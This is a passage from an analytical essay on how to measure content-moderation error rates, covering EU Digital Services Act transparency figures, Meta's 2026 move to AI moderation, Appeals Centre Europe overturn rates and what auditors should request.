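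Appeals are a second kind of evidence. The European Commission reports that in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Almost 50 million reversals show that platforms make many mistakes, but the share of appeals reversed is not the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If 45 of the 90 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 105 of the other 910, the platform should reverse 45 of 150 appeals, or 30%. It should also reverse 30% if 300 of the 1,000 removals were wrong and every user was equally likely to appeal, so a 30% reversal rate is consistent with an error rate of either 9% or 30%.

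Authors also have no reason to appeal when their harmful posts stay up, so their appeals provide no information about those posts. The second decision can be as wrong as the first, particularly if similar software makes both.

Outside reviewers have no stake in a low error rate. Very large platforms in the EU must have an independent audit every year, and users can take disputes to certified independent bodies. These bodies can find that a platform misapplied its own rules in a particular case, but they can't measure how often this happens because they only see the cases people bring.

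### Meta's change in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for moderation and rely less on outside contractors. It would deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta reported that in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

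In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that AI tools were handling half of Meta's content review tasks and that the company wanted to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year.

In July, the New York Times reported on people who had lost their accounts by mistake. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. A Meta spokesman said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about, and that the new ones made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more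 violations.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the automated systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who called the situation "really a mess". *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) reproduces a passage from the Guardian article, which reports that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. Meta repeated its figures of 13% and 10%, this time describing them as averages from its latest tests.

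An outside count of account takedowns also rose. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the count includes only cases the group learned about, and publicity about wrongful bans may have prompted more people to report theirs.

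### The narrow figure and the average

Meta's systems did far better on adult sexual solicitation than they did on average. In that category they made over 60% fewer mistakes and found twice as many violations, while the averages were 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations. This fits the idea that clear criteria are easier to automate. A moderator can usually recognise an offer of paid sex from the post itself, but may need to know who is speaking, and to whom, before deciding whether a slur is an attack or a quotation.

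But this is weak evidence for the idea. Meta chose which result to announce, and the best of many categories would be well above average even if clarity had no effect. Solicitation isn't entirely clear either, since people can disguise an offer with code words or emoji. The March figure came from early tests, and the later tests may have used different posts, versions of the systems and human reviewers. Neither statement gives the number of posts or defines a mistake, which could mean any wrong decision or only the removal of a harmless post. A proper test would have people rate the clarity of each rule beforehand, then give the reviewers and the software the same posts from every category.

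Some categories can also get worse even when the average improves. Suppose there are ten categories and human reviewers make the same number of mistakes in each. If the software makes 60% fewer mistakes than they do in three categories but only 13% fewer overall, it makes about 7% more in the other seven combined.

By the same arithmetic, Meta's average and its employees' complaints about languages could both be accurate. Suppose people make 80% of their mistakes on English posts and 20% on posts in other languages. If the software makes 25% fewer mistakes than people in English and 35% more in the other languages, the total falls by 13% (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 35). These numbers are invented, but they show why Meta would need to publish results by language to answer the complaints. The 98% figure doesn't answer them, because software can process a language without judging posts in it accurately.

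A relative improvement also doesn't show how many mistakes remain. If 9% of the removals people made were wrong and the software's error rate was 13% lower, 7.8% of its removals would be wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, Meta would need about 8,800 labelled removals by people and as many by software, or fewer if both judged the same posts. Meta could easily collect that many across all languages, but it would be hard to do so for a language with few speakers.

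### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must report every six months and break the figures down by the EU's 24 official languages. Earlier reports used different formats and categories, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template. The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

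According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), people can now easily compare the number of decisions across platforms. The error figures are much harder to compare. The table gives the overall values Trujillo and colleagues collected. Accuracy is the share of all items the software handled correctly, and recall is the share of violations it caught. The last column is calculated from the other three.

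| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violations as a share of the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most about 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 75% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
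| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no possible value |

Facebook's accuracy of 1.00 means little because violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules, and the software removes 52 of those and two harmless ones. It has missed 48 violations, almost half, but has made only 50 mistakes in total, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00. Its precision is 52/54, or 0.96.

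The last column comes from the formula

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1/precision − 1))

Dividing the overall error rate by the number of mistakes per violation, counting both violations missed and harmless items removed, gives the share of items that were violations. For TikTok, this is 0.082 / 0.085, or 96%. The platforms evidently calculated their figures on very different material, since nearly everything in TikTok's calculation was a violation, while violations were rare in Facebook's, as they are among ordinary posts. Comparing TikTok's recall of 0.938 with Facebook's 0.52 is therefore meaningless. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall allow an error rate of at most about 11%, while its accuracy implies 16%. Snapchat may have averaged results from several sets.

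A likely explanation for TikTok's numbers is that it counted removals made by people as the violations its software had missed. Automated systems carried out 93.8% of its removals in that period, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and its reported recall is also 0.938. If the calculation included only removed content, with no posts that TikTok had rightly left up, the reported precision and recall would give an accuracy of 0.917, close to the 0.918 TikTok reported. If this explanation is right, violations that both the software and the moderators missed don't count against the software, and the recall figure measures the share of removals that were automated.

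TikTok's precision of 97.6% is easier to interpret, but it still leaves many mistakes. The platform removed about 112 million items in the EU in those six months. If 93.8% of the removals were automated and 2.4% of those were wrong, software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items.

Another TikTok figure suggests a higher error rate for videos. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says the platform removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after review. That is 4.8%, twice the error rate implied by the EU precision figure, even though reinstatements include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The two numbers cover different regions, and the EU total also includes comments, which may be easier to judge than videos. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an EU total of only 27.8 million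 for half a year before the platform counted comments. A change in what a platform counts can therefore alter its precision even if its software doesn't change.

Automation at TikTok has since increased slightly. In the first half of 2026, the platform removed about 104 million items in the EU, and software handled 94.1% of them without human involvement (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The number of human moderators for the region had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

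Platforms leave out many of the required figures by language. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Figures by country are a poor substitute in a country like Belgium, where people post in several languages.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the public database, which should describe the same decisions. TikTok reported 259 million restrictions made on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained 169 million. YouTube reported 30 million for user content, but the database contained 170,000. The two sources also differ on how much is automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked almost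 all of its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually made them on the day the content appeared. Outsiders can't use records like these to calculate separate error rates for people and software.

### Cases that reached Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms. Its staff check whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account, but the platform doesn't have to accept their conclusion. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform failed to supply the content and the Centre decided for the user by default. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. This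 rate depends on which cases are included, and counting the defaults as mistakes would raise it to 88%.

The table gives results for the reviewed cases only, in the categories with the most cases or the clearest contrasts.

| Category | Removals: share overturned | Content left up: share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 61% of 36 | 43% of 21 |
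| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Fraud and scams | 58% of 33 | 80% of 45 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
| Harassment and bullying | 43% of 40 | 37% of 79 |
| Misinformation | 0% of 12 | 31% of 310 |

The Centre overturned removals more often for restricted goods than for hate speech, and decisions to leave content up more often for fraud than for hate speech. These results don't fit the pattern we would expect if contested criteria simply led to more errors. In that case, hate speech and misinformation should have the highest rates, and rules on selling drugs or weapons should have some of the lowest.

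Some of these differences may be due to chance. With only 45 fraud cases, the 95% interval runs from 66% to 89%, which includes the 70% for hate speech. The gap between 65% and 45% for removals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the users who brought these cases were not a random sample.

Because users choose whether to appeal, a rule that produces more wrong removals can have a lower overturn rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts under each of two rules. The first rule is clear, and 20 removals are wrong. Users can tell whether they broke it, so ten of the 20 whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and only five of the other 980 do. A reviewer would overturn 10 of those 15 removals, or 67%. The second rule is vague, and 200 removals are wrong. Users can't tell whether they broke it, so one in ten appeals regardless of merit, which gives 20 justified appeals and 80 unjustified ones.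 The reviewer would overturn only 20% of the appealed removals, even though the vague rule produced ten times as many wrong ones.

Campaign groups also affect which cases are reviewed. Three organisations that work against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up, so they probably supplied most of the 1,433 hate speech cases. The Centre overturned 68% of the decisions they challenged. These groups know the rules and look for violations. Their cases may also resemble each other, so the 1,433 cases may provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

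Their cases can still suggest which languages are worth checking. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, which mostly involved posts in Slovak. The Polish group NEVER AGAIN won 64%, mostly with posts in Polish. Platforms may moderate Slovak less well than Polish, or digiQ may have chosen stronger cases.

Platforms also influence the sample, because they decide whether to send the content. They sent it in fewer than 600 of nearly 1,800 decided disputes about removals, and in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. If they send content more readily when they expect to win, the published rates are too low. For posts that are still online, the Centre can open the user's link instead, so those results depend less on the platforms' cooperation.

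The Centre's figures also combine decisions by people and by software. A high rate for fraud could come from software that misses scams or from people who dismiss users' reports too quickly, so the figures can't show whether clear criteria are easier to automate.

The two columns together suggest another explanation, that platforms are stricter about some kinds of content than others. For restricted goods, the Centre overturned most removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave content up, as one would expect if platforms removed too much. The pattern was reversed for hate speech, which suggests that they removed too little. A developer could reduce such errors by changing the threshold at which software acts, even if the software got no better at telling violations from harmless posts. This is only a hypothesis, since different people bring the two kinds of case, but an auditor could test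 it with random samples.

### What an auditor should request

An auditor should first ask for random samples of both removed content and content left up. Removals are cheap to check because, at a precision of about 91%, 126 labeled removals give a margin of error of five percentage points. Checking ten categories in each of 24 languages would take about 30,000 removals. With three raters per item, that costs about $90,000 at a dollar per label, or $900,000 if careful work costs ten dollars per label. Where a small language has fewer than 126 removals in a category, people can label all of them.

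Content left up is harder to check because violations are rare. Measuring a recall of about 52% to within five points takes about 380 violations. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rule, finding that many means labeling about 380,000 random posts. The auditor can label far fewer by oversampling posts that software scored as suspicious or that users reported, then weighting the results as described earlier for rare failures.

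The platform should also provide the counts behind every rate: violations caught, violations missed, harmless posts removed and harmless posts left alone. Readers can then recalculate accuracy, precision and recall, and see the mix of violating and harmless posts in the test. The platform should report these counts separately for decisions by people and by software, and for each category and language, and state which version of the rules applied. If it compares people with software, both should judge the same posts.

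Several raters should label each post without seeing the platform's decision or each other's labels, and they should know the language and the country well enough to recognise local slurs and code words. The auditor should ask for every rater's label, not just the majority label. If raters split on a third of the removals in a category, the precision for that category depends heavily on who the raters were, and a 13% difference between people and software could disappear with a different set.
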